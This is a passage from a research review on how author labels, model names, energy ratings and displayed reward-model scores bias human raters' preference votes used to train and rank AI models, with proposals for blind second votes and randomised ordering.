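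In a newer experiment, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern and a much larger effect. Their study, *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should keep fearing snakes because this fear has saved lives in the past. Each participant saw one of four labels on every comment, or no label. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance.

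| Label | Logic of comments with a fallacy (out of 5) | Trust in the commenter (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The human label raised the rating of faulty comments by almost a full point compared with no label, while the AI label hardly changed it. Ratings of sound comments were similar under every label, although their average of 3.84 left room for the human label to raise them too. People seem to have given supposed human authors the benefit of the doubt when an argument was weak, and they were no less confident in those ratings.

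Word order in the mixed labels also mattered. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas refined by a person. They treated the first almost like human writing and the second almost like AI writing.

Some studies find that AI labels make readers judge a text less favorably. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes one experiment in which labeling human-written text as AI-assisted lowered trust, and another in which an AI label had no significant effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports lower perceived accuracy but few broader effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research up to October 2025, cites a study in which AI labels made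 political arguments less persuasive.

Some of the disagreement may come from researchers asking different questions. *LLM or Human?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which readers thought less of a writer's qualifications and effort after learning that the writer had used AI, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. A rater comparing two answers judges the text, so a study that measures opinions of the writer could overstate the effect of labels on preference votes.

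### Why the effects differ in size

The two studies that swapped labels found quite different effects, though their unlabelled votes were close to even in both. An even split can come from very different sets of pairs. If every pair is a toss-up, a label pull of 0.69 raises the labelled side's share from 50% to 67%. If the labelled text is instead clearly better in half of the pairs and clearly worse in the other half, by 2 units of strength each way, its share without labels is still 50%, but the same pull raises it only to 57%. Queneau's exercises vary a great deal, so some of those pairs were probably lopsided.

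One of the exercises bans the letter "e". The human version follows this rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When the label credited it to Queneau, 6 of 33 did. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the more prestigious label made people more likely to choose a text with an obvious flaw. The workers in the study by Zhu and colleagues judged qualities such as readability, which are harder to check than a banned letter.

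People may also use a label to save effort. Participants in the literary experiment took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them. In the fallacy experiment, those who saw either of the labels that put the human first finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took 28 minutes on average. If labels replace some of the reading, they should influence hurried raters most. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per task and needed an approval rate of only 80% on past work, so some may have used the labels as a shortcut.

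Showing two labels side by side probably also strengthens the effect, because it draws attention to who wrote each text. Participants in Zhang and Gosline's study saw only one kind of label and had nothing to compare it with, which may help explain why the effect was so small. But this can't be the whole explanation, since participants in the fallacy experiment also saw only one label and responded strongly. They may have relied on the label more because fallacies are hard to spot.

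### Choosing between two AI answers

These figures do not carry over directly to an arena. If both answers are marked "AI", the two labels have the same effect and *b* is zero, whether people favour humans or dislike machines. A rater who sees "Claude" and "GPT" is responding to something else, such as loyalty to a company or a bad experience with its product. None of these four experiments showed people two AI answers under different model names, or tested labels that describe a model's quality, such as its rank. The effect of a model name could be larger or smaller than that of "human", and it would probably vary more from one rater to another.

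The results apply more directly when raters compare a model with a person. With its citations removed, WebGPT won 69% of its comparisons with Reddit answers. If its raters had seen true labels and responded like the workers who read the rephrased introductions, it would have won only about 53%. Removing the citations may therefore have been worthwhile even if some raters could still tell which answer was the model's.

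Zhu and colleagues also worry that if raters favour whatever they believe a person wrote, a model trained on their votes may learn to sound human whether or not this makes its answers better. This risk is greater when some answers in a dataset come from people, or when raters think they might, than in an arena, where users know both answers come from AI.

### When a rater has worked on the draft

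Raters can also learn where an answer came from without labels. A rater who has edited a model's draft will remember it when comparing it with a rival answer, and would score close to 1 on a blinding index. Accepting the draft unchanged doesn't solve this, because the rater has still read it and judged it good enough, and voting for the rival would mean reversing that judgment.

Meta's method for training its Llama 3 models shows how an edited answer can enter the data without any blind comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the steps:

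1. For each prompt, two different models each write an answer.
2. A rater picks the better one and says how much better it is, from "marginally" to "significantly".
3. For some prompts, the rater then improves the chosen answer, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to fix.
4. The edited answer ranks first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

The reward model then learns to score the edited answer above the other two. The edited answer ranks first automatically, without the rater having to confirm that the edit was an improvement. Meta describes a general quality check on its data, but not a separate comparison for the edited answers. It shuffles the three answers before showing them to the reward model, which keeps the model from learning to favour a position but cannot correct a wrong ranking.

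Most edits probably help, because the rater is trying to improve the answer, but some don't. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which one group of people criticised AI answers and another edited them in response. Early on, editors often ignored the criticism and changed what they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers suggest this is because deleting text is easier than writing it.

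A method where a model makes the edits relies on the same assumption. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight passages they disliked, then had a model rewrite these one at a time. They counted each new version as better than the one before, which produced 1,303 comparisons from 277 answers. The researchers acknowledge that some steps may have made an answer worse, for instance by leaving it in a mix of two styles. Even so, in human comparisons their best model scored 169 Elo points higher than one trained on ordinary votes, though the interval runs from 4 to 247.

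Errors that always go in the same direction are a bigger worry, because more data will not average them out. If raters overvalue their own edits, the reward model will learn to favour whatever those raters like to add or remove.

Raters probably become more attached to a draft the more they work on it. According to *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people feel less ownership of a text when AI does most of the writing. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which people felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. A rater who has rewritten half an answer may therefore be a worse judge of it than one who accepted it unchanged. But these studies measured ownership, and people who feel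 that a text is theirs can still see that another is better.

Projects differ in how much help from language models they allow. Wang and colleagues prohibited the people who criticised answers from using them. The people who label data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, may use them to check answers. Checking a fact with a model is less of a problem than editing a draft it wrote, unless the model also wrote one of the answers and the rater recognises the wording.

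### Passing the pair to a second rater

The suggested remedy is to give the comparison to a second rater who has never seen the draft. The second rater gets the prompt and both answers in the same format and random order, with no edit history or other hint that one is an edited draft. If the first rater looked something up, the second should see the same source. Otherwise, the second rater might prefer the unedited answer only because they don't know it contains a mistake.

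The label experiments suggest that even a vague tag is worth removing. A project could describe an edited draft as "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance", and in the fallacy experiment the choice between the two changed the rating of faulty comments by about 0.8 points out of 5.

Linguists have used a similar procedure for years. For *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations, the researchers assigned each annotated sentence to a second person, randomly and double-blind. This reviewer had to approve or change each annotation individually, so that nobody could approve a whole sentence at once, and a third person settled disagreements. The reviewers could see the first person's decisions, but a second rater of AI answers should not see the first vote, since it would be another hint about which answer to choose.

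Testing the remedy properly would require the editor and a second rater to vote on the same pairs. Two published studies do something similar, but neither was designed to measure how the two votes differ.

Wang and colleagues had eight in-house raters compare a model's ordinary answers with answers that an AI system had revised. Three raters compared each pair of answers, shown in random order. Across the 44 valid prompts, the raters judged the revised answer better for 16 (36%), worse for 7 and about the same for 21, even though a reward model had already picked each revised answer from several candidates. Automatically ranking the revised answer first, as in the Llama 3 procedure, would have counted all 44 as improvements. The sample is small, and no human editor was involved.

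In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 writers edited 1,057 AI-written paragraphs. Twelve of them later ranked three versions of a paragraph: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by an AI model. Experienced editors are well qualified to rank these versions, but the ranking is a fair check on the edits only if nobody ranks a paragraph they edited. Three of the writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 changes per paragraph and the other two about 6, so a different rater may well find some of a writer's edits unnecessary.

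A disagreement between the two raters doesn't prove that the editor was biased. The four people who compared answers for CH-Wang and colleagues had not edited those answers, and they still agreed only moderately (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). To measure the bias, researchers would have to compare averages over many pairs. If editors preferred their own version 90% of the time and second raters preferred it 70% of the time, the gap would be 1.35 in log-odds, about twice the effect of the human label on the rephrased introductions. Researchers could also add a third group who had not seen the draft but were told which answer was edited. This would show how much of the gap comes from knowing the source and how much from having done the editing.

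The main drawback of a second vote on every pair is cost, since comparing two long answers took about seven minutes in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues. A developer could instead send a random sample of edited answers to second raters, and stop automatically ranking edited answers first if too many in the sample lost.

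## Telling users a model's rank or energy use

When both answers come from AI, a label saying so favours neither. But knowing a model's rank, its energy use or the company that made it could change how users judge the same text.

### Five stars or three for the same model

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had 365 British crowd workers use a chatbot to plan a week's holiday for two on £2,000. Each person first chose between two models, both called Gregale. One was rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three, but GPT-4o mini wrote the replies for both.

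The researchers randomly chose 173 of the participants to see energy labels too, modelled on the European A-to-G ratings for household appliances. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model a B. Of the people who saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy labels.

After the task, participants rated their satisfaction and the quality of the chatbot's replies, each with three questions on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings only among the 173 people who had seen energy labels:

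| Median | Chose five stars (105 people) | Chose three stars (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Prompts sent | 4 | 4.5 |

The gap in satisfaction is equivalent to answering two of the three questions one point lower. Judging by the published test statistics, a randomly chosen five-star user would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen three-star user about 63% of the time, with ties counted as half.

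Since the model was the same, its quality can't explain the gap. Klesel and Messer call it a placebo effect, in which people who expect less think they have received less. This is plausible, but the participants chose their own label, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who expects little from chatbots has less reason to insist on five stars, and might have given any chatbot a lower rating. The energy labels also had more influence on people who cared about the environment, who may be harder to please. Choosing could also matter, if people who gave up two stars to save energy kept looking for signs of what they had lost.

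Because energy labels were assigned at random, comparing the average satisfaction of everyone who saw them with that of everyone who didn't would help check this. If the three-star label lowers satisfaction, the group that saw energy labels should be slightly less satisfied, because more of its members chose three stars. If three-star users were less satisfied only because dissatisfied people tended to choose that option, the two averages should be the same. A true drop of 0.67 points per person would lower the energy-label group's average by about 0.23 points, which is only just detectable with 365 people. The paper does not report this comparison, although its data are public. The check also assumes that energy labels don't affect satisfaction in other ways, such as by making people feel guilty about using a model rated F.

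Assigning the description at random avoids most of these problems. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. In an experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without this description. They rated their own performance higher when they believed the AI was helping, but their error rate did not change significantly. The researchers recommend testing new AI systems against a sham version, as drug trials do with a placebo, because a description alone can make a system seem better.

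### Swapping the model's name

The closest experiment to a random swap of real model names on human raters is in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned each of 162 people to one of six models: three generations of GPT and three of Claude. Before using it, each person read a page introducing either that model or another from the same family, so someone who read about GPT-5 could be talking to GPT-3.5. Each of the 18 combinations of real and stated model had nine participants.

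The page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's position on Arena's leaderboards, so participants saw a simplified version of its rank. They then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials.

| Average rating | Told it was a better model | Told the truth | Told it was a weaker model |
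|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use, before use (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence, before use (out of 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Met expectations on the last task (out of 3) | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |

The first two rows show the effect of the description alone, since nobody had used a model yet. They probably understate the difference between the top and bottom descriptions, because some people in each of the outer groups had read about the middle model. If the effect is additive, the gap in perceived intelligence between those two descriptions would be about one point instead of 0.67.

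During use, people who had read about a better model than the one they were using lowered their ratings, and people who had read about a weaker one raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, though they did not test the remaining gap separately. The people who read about a better model had also used weaker models on average, because the best model could not be presented as better than it was. The cleanest test would compare the final ratings of everyone who read about the top model with those of everyone who read about the bottom one, whichever model they used.

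The last row shows that a flattering description can also lower a rating. People who expected a weaker model were more likely to say the model exceeded their expectations, though they had also used better models on average. A survey may therefore favour famous models if it asks "How good was it?" and obscure ones if it asks "Was it better than you expected?"

The model people actually used had a statistically significant effect on the quality of their work, but the description did not. Yet changes in people's opinions of the model were almost unrelated to that quality and much more closely related to whether the model had met expectations. The researchers conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

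This goes further than their evidence. Someone in a good mood might say both that the model met their expectations and that it was intelligent, which would produce a strong correlation between the two. The quality scores came from GPT-5 and correlated at only about 0.3 with human graders' scores. The human graders agreed with one another no better. An unreliable measure of quality will show a weak relation to opinions even if quality matters a lot. Arena voters also compare two answers without seeing the models' names, whereas these participants each used one model and had read about it beforehand.

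The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name either, because the scores and release year changed with it. Every group had a description, so we don't know whether the better descriptions raised ratings or the worse ones lowered them.

A label may change what people think of a model without changing how they respond to its answers. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that argued against their position. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, but they randomly introduced it as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Before the debate, people trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions less, but they trusted its competence no less. The two chatbots changed people's minds about equally. The study measured persuasion rather than raters' votes, and the invented names had no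 reputation of their own, but the result is a reason not to infer a change in votes from a change in trust.

Real names have reputations, even among people who have never used the product. In the survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among the three platforms they trusted most. For Gemini the figure was 60%. People who knew of Claude but had never used it trusted it less than its users did. If opinions of answer quality follow the same pattern, the name "Claude" would raise its ratings from some raters and have little effect on ratings from others, and no single value of *b* would describe both groups.

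No one appears to have published an experiment that swaps real model names on pairs of answers and records people's votes. Researchers have done this with AI judges, as in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025). To test people, researchers could repeat Zhu and colleagues' label-swapping experiment almost unchanged, replacing the labels "human" and "AI" with model names.

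### Telling voters about energy after a blind vote

In Klesel and Messer's experiment, people saw the energy labels before reading any answers. Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, disclosed energy use only after users had voted, so that it could not affect their initial judgment. Their arena compares a larger and a smaller model from the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and users vote without knowing which is which. Those who choose the larger model are then told that the other answer used less energy and asked whether they would change their choice "assuming a loss in quality".

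On average, about 46% of these users switched, ranging from 41% to 52% across model families. Before the follow-up question, the larger and smaller models were less than two percentage points apart overall. Afterwards, according to the researchers, users chose the smaller models more than 75% of the time.

The way the researchers calculated the second result explains much of the change. They used these formulas, in which "switched" is the fraction of the larger model's voters who changed their minds:

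smaller model's final share = its blind wins + all ties + (larger model's blind wins × switched)

larger model's final share = its blind wins × (1 − switched)

Suppose each model wins 40% of the blind votes and the other 20% are ties. If 46% of the larger model's voters switch, the smaller model gains 18.4 points from them and 20 points from the ties, and ends with about 78%. More than half of that gain comes from voters who had called a tie and never said that energy mattered to them.

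| Treatment of ties | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the smaller model | 78% | 22% | 224 |
| Left out | 73% | 27% | 173 |
| Split evenly | 68% | 32% | 134 |

It is reasonable to guess that people who see no difference in quality would choose the answer that used less energy, but the site could have asked them.

The site also asked only people who had chosen the larger model, so the follow-up could not take votes away from the smaller model. Some of the smaller model's voters would probably have switched too if asked, because some people change their minds whenever they have a chance to reconsider, and others may take high energy use as a sign of a more capable model. If 10% of them had switched, the smaller model's share of the vote, with ties split evenly, would have been 64% instead of 68%. The models would have finished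 level if 46% had switched, but that many people would hardly switch to the less efficient model.

The wording is another problem. Users learn one new fact, which favours switching, and are immediately asked whether they want to switch. They aren't told how much energy they would save, and they lose nothing by switching because they have already read both answers. Some may have said yes because it seemed responsible. The phrase about a loss in quality could discourage switching or suggest that users ought to accept the loss. When Klesel and Messer told people about both performance and energy, 61% still chose the five-star model with the F rating. Those people faced a different decision because they chose before reading any answers, but the finding suggests that the result depends heavily on which facts people see together.

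The blind votes may not have stayed entirely neutral either. Most of the data came from students on an online course, who each had to compare answers to ten questions. After seeing the follow-up question once, they knew what the arena was about and which choice would prompt it. Some may then have favoured answers that looked as if they came from a small model. In the GPT families, users preferred the smaller model even before the follow-up, which Arriaga and colleagues suggest could be due to the questions or the users. They don't compare students' first votes with their later ones, which would help test whether seeing the follow-up influenced later votes.

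The sample is also less varied than it may seem, because 295 of the 694 questions came from five assigned exercises, including a slogan, a recipe and a four-line poem. Only about 59 students may therefore have supplied most of the votes. The researchers acknowledge that the study is small and limited to Spanish.

They conclude that larger models are not worth the extra energy for most requests. The nearly even blind vote is better evidence for this than the 75%, because it suggests that users saw little difference in quality on these fairly easy tasks. The switches don't show that anyone had misjudged an answer, because a person can still think the larger model's answer is better and decide that the improvement isn't worth the energy.

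### Recording both judgments

Despite these problems, asking for a blind vote before disclosing anything is a good design. The first vote can go into a ranking of answer quality, and the second shows how the same person judges the same answers after the disclosure. Comparing the two votes avoids the differences in taste or questions that could exist between people who saw the label and people who didn't.

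To make the comparison fair, the site should ask every voter to choose again, including those who voted for the smaller model or a tie. It could use a neutral question such as "Which answer do you prefer now?" A randomly chosen group should get the same question with no new information, to show how many people switch anyway. If 46% of people who voted for the larger model switched after learning about energy use and 15% switched without that information, the information would account for 31 percentage points.

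This method could still underestimate a label effect, because people may stick to their first vote to appear consistent. Showing a separate group the label from the start would reveal how much this matters. Regular voters would also come to expect the disclosure, so the first comparison each person makes is the most useful.

The French government's arena is well placed to run such a test because it already reveals the models' names and an energy estimate after the vote. Termignon and colleagues do not describe a second vote after this reveal. The site could show some users only the names and others only the energy estimate, then ask both groups to vote again. Its operators would need to treat the energy figures with some caution because they have to estimate the size of proprietary models. They expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through an online course in digital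 skills, so the test would have enough participants.

Without a blind vote, it is hard to tell how much a model's name affected the results. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 students compare answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude to ten questions about digital circuits. The students knew the models' names throughout and chose which pair to compare. The researchers designed it this way to include the influence of brands as it occurs in real life. GPT received the most votes for overall preference and correctness, although Gemini did better when an AI judge compared the answers with the official solutions. On the first seven questions, where no model was fully correct, 68% of the students' judgments marked a wrong answer as right.

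GPT's lead might come from its reputation, or from a clear and confident style that would have impressed the students even without the name. Letting the students choose the pairs of models makes it harder to tell which, as it does in Arena's Side by Side mode. The students could have voted blind on randomly assigned pairs, then seen the names and voted again. This would have separated the two explanations and still recorded the students' realistic, informed preference.

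The reverse problem arises when a company uses only a blind comparison to investigate complaints from people who knew which model they were using. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, some users complained that the new model was cold and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators compare the two in 850 conversations on personal topics, such as life advice and venting. The models appeared as "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties.

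Surge AI describes this as a clear preference, but with one vote per conversation, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's five-point lead runs from about −1 to 11 points. The company sells human evaluations to AI developers and paid for this one itself, so it benefits if the result makes such evaluations look useful, whichever model wins. The blinding may also have been weak, because GPT-4o used more emoji and GPT-5 often ended with a formulaic offer of further help. Raters who had followed the complaints online could have guessed which model was which, and Surge does not report checking whether they did.

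A nearly even blind vote doesn't prove that the complaints were about the name. The people who complained may have been unusually fond of GPT-4o's style, or upset at losing a model they had used for months, a loss that a single conversation can't reproduce. Surge could at least have measured how much knowing the model changed its own evaluators' preferences by revealing the names after each vote and asking again.

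## Showing raters a machine's score

Unlike a model's name or energy rating, a reward score comes from a model trained on earlier votes, and the new votes will train that model's successor. If raters see the score and follow it, the next reward model learns the current one's errors as though people had endorsed them. Developers need raters to show them where the current scores are wrong, since they can calculate the scores themselves without raters.

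### How copied votes preserve a model's errors

Suppose one answer in every pair really is better. A rater working alone picks it 75% of the time, the reward model scores it higher 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The interface then displays the scores, and the rater follows them on a random 30% of pairs and judges the rest alone.

| | Scores hidden | Rater copies 30% |
|---|---|---|
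| Votes for the better answer | 75% | 73.5% |
| Votes that agree with the reward model | 60% | 72% |
| Reward model's errors that the rater confirms | 25% | 47.5% |
| Wrong votes that repeat an error by the reward model | 30% | 54% |

The third row is the most important. When the model is wrong, an unaided rater makes the same mistake 25% of the time. A rater who copies the model's score on 30% of pairs makes it on all of those pairs and on 25% of the rest, which raises the rate to 47.5% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25).

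Accuracy hardly changes because copying corrects some mistakes while causing others. Among 2,000 votes, copying would change 240. In 135 of these the rater would give up a right answer for the model's wrong one, and in 105 the rater would give up a wrong answer for the model's right one, for a net loss of 30 correct votes. An accuracy check would show little wrong, but the share of votes the reward model predicts correctly would rise from 60% to 72%, although the model is the same.

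Hiring more raters does not solve this. A majority of three unaided raters would confirm only 16% of the model's errors. If each of them copied 30% of the scores, the majority would confirm 46%, almost as many as a single rater who copied at the same rate. Once raters copy more than a third of the scores, they are wrong more often than right on the pairs the model got wrong, and adding raters makes the majority wrong more often.

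The training data would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the pull of the scores is proportional to the gap between them. With *q* for an answer's quality, *s* for its displayed score and *k* for the strength of the pull, the votes follow this formula:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid((q_A − q_B) + k(s_A − s_B))

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which each answer has strength *q* + *ks*. As with a model name that raters always see, the votes alone cannot separate *q* from *ks*.

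The assumption that raters and the reward model make independent errors is optimistic. If both overrate long answers, unaided raters will confirm more than 25% of the model's errors. Hiding the score prevents it from biasing raters further, but doesn't remove the bias they already share with the model.

### Experiments with displayed predictions

No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly shows people a reward model's scores beside two chatbot answers and measures how their votes change. The closest older evidence is about recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or programme and then learn from the person's rating.

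In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues showed users predicted ratings for films, some of them deliberately wrong. Users tended to rate towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, though they could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions. The researchers warned that ratings influenced by a system's predictions might be less useful for making recommendations to other people.

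*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it out of five. Before giving their rating, most of them saw one that a system had supposedly predicted for them, some before the episode and others just after. The researchers had set this prediction at 1.5 or 4.5. They told a further set of participants that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative. Each group had about 30 people.

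| Average rating | Predicted 4.5 | Predicted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before watching | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| Prediction after watching | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Tentative prediction before watching | 3.08 | 2.83 |
| No prediction | 3.22 | 3.22 |

Showing the prediction after the episode had about the same effect as showing it before. If reward scores work the same way, the score will influence raters' votes even if they read both answers before seeing it, so they have to vote before it appears.

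Calling the prediction tentative reduced the gap between the high and low groups from 0.70 points to 0.25, which was no longer statistically significant. Such a warning might help, but the groups were so small that the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers raised or lowered real predictions by up to 1.5 points. Each point of change moved ratings by about 0.35 points. Because this effect was roughly linear, the formula above makes the pull proportional to the score gap. The result also suggests that showing scores of 7.1 and 7.0 side by side would do little harm, unless the interface highlighted the higher one as the winner. The researchers later found that showing predictions as graphics reduced the bias without removing it (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, 2019).

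*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which people chose between two short segments of behaviour in a simulated task. People could judge a segment only by the reward collected during it, or also by how good a position it ended in. When the researchers displayed the reward collected in each segment, the final position had much less influence on people's choices. This is close to showing raters a machine's score, except that the numbers were correct and the researchers wanted people to follow them.

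### Labels suggested by an AI

For text, the best evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowd workers labelled quotes from community conversations. The main set contained 200 quotes about health and vaccination, and workers chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw GPT-4's suggested themes with each quote and others saw none. Five workers labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

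Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. Workers who saw its suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. They still adopted the suggestions when the display said they came from AI. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while workers with suggestions applied it to 19.

The researchers then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. They calculated its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. This increase is the same illusion as the rise from 60% to 72% in the example. The workers also agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions. All five accepted 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and up to 38% with them. A project that uses agreement between raters to check quality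 would have mistaken this for an improvement.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, since workers with suggestions took no less time and did about as well on the attention checks. Some suggestions may have pointed out themes that unaided workers had missed, and the labels are so subjective that it is hard to say which set is better. But the assisted labels are a poor independent test of GPT-4.

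*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) comes closest to an ordinary preference vote. Some raters chose between two chatbot answers without help, while others also read an AI's arguments about them. On one pair, all three unaided raters chose answer A, as the original user had. The assisted raters all chose B. One argument they had read was that A's closing questions about a film seemed out of place. The raters could not see the earlier conversation, which might have explained those questions, so B may not have been the wrong choice. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate how assistance can mislead, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens. They also hid the AI's confidence from raters, so the study did not test the effect of showing a number.

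### How readily annotators accept a false statement

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice false information about their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, the site showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for an explanation. Four of these ten times, it showed the answer the person had rejected.

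Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the site showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

The figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and a swap counted as detected only if they mentioned it in their explanation. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed the site had a fault. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Wu argues that this makes no practical difference because a platform records the same data either way. That would be true if platforms swapped people's choices, but a person who goes along with a wrong heading hasn't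 necessarily changed their preference. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how many votes a displayed score would change.

It does cast doubt on one possible safeguard, making raters explain their votes. Explanations of the swapped answers were about as long as those of answers that hadn't been swapped, and took about as much time to write. A rater who had copied a score could probably also give a convincing reason for it.

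Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. They expect this to happen more with ambiguous or value-laden questions than when one answer is clearly better. To detect these preferences, they suggest asking the same question again later and checking whether the answers match. A displayed score could defeat this check, because an annotator who follows the same score both times will look consistent.

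### Selecting pairs by score and sorting answers

Developers can use scores to choose which pairs raters judge without showing them the scores. They might choose pairs with similar scores, since the reward model is least certain about these. A rater who knows this rule still can't tell from it which answer scored higher. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge long research reports, leaves out pairs whose machine scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, so that the remaining comparisons are difficult.

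Hiding the scores matters more when close pairs are selected, because a label influences raters most when two answers are similar in quality. Errors on close pairs also seem to do more damage in training. In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing 30% of the votes. When the reversed votes were on the closest pairs, the smaller of two models disagreed with a version trained on the unaltered votes for 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when they were on the most clear-cut pairs. Reversing a random 10% of votes lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice the errors.

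Scores can also leak through the order of the answers. Software that generates and scores several answers may store the highest-scoring one first. If the interface keeps this order, position bias always helps the higher-scoring answer. If the bias were as strong as on Copilot Arena and the two answers were equally good, sorting by score would make 86% of votes agree with the reward model, compared with 50% in random order, even if raters didn't know the answers were sorted.

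Raters might not report such a bias either. Wu describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

A preselected option or a file name such as "candidate_1" could also reveal which answer scored higher. Position does not reveal it if the software randomizes the order separately for each pair and ignores the scores. Developers can check this by counting how often the higher-scored answer appeared on the left. With 1,000 pairs, the share should usually fall between 47% and 53%.

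### What collection protocols hide

Lambert calls designing these interfaces more of an art than a science, because researchers have not thoroughly studied the effects of small changes. Some published protocols nevertheless keep machine judgments away from raters, as *FigmaEval* did. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared a model's answers to 150 prompts before and after training. For each prompt, they saw the prompt and two anonymous answers in random order.

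*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a stricter separation. An expert labelled 320 chatbot responses to users who disagreed with the chatbot, and a second expert labelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the first expert's labels or those of an AI judge. On the hardest question, the AI judge agreed with the first expert (0.52) about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (0.54), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both experts had seen the AI's labels, the agreement figures would probably have been higher but less informative.

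Human checks can fail for the same reason. The correct answers in *DeepResearch RewardBench* come from AI judges' scores, so the test is partly circular when it grades other AI models. The paper's defence is that people verified the labels. Three annotators with PhDs independently ranked the reports for each task, then discussed any disagreements. This is a good defence if the annotators didn't know the machine's ranking, but a much weaker one if they were approving a ranking they had already seen.

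### Help that leaves the vote independent

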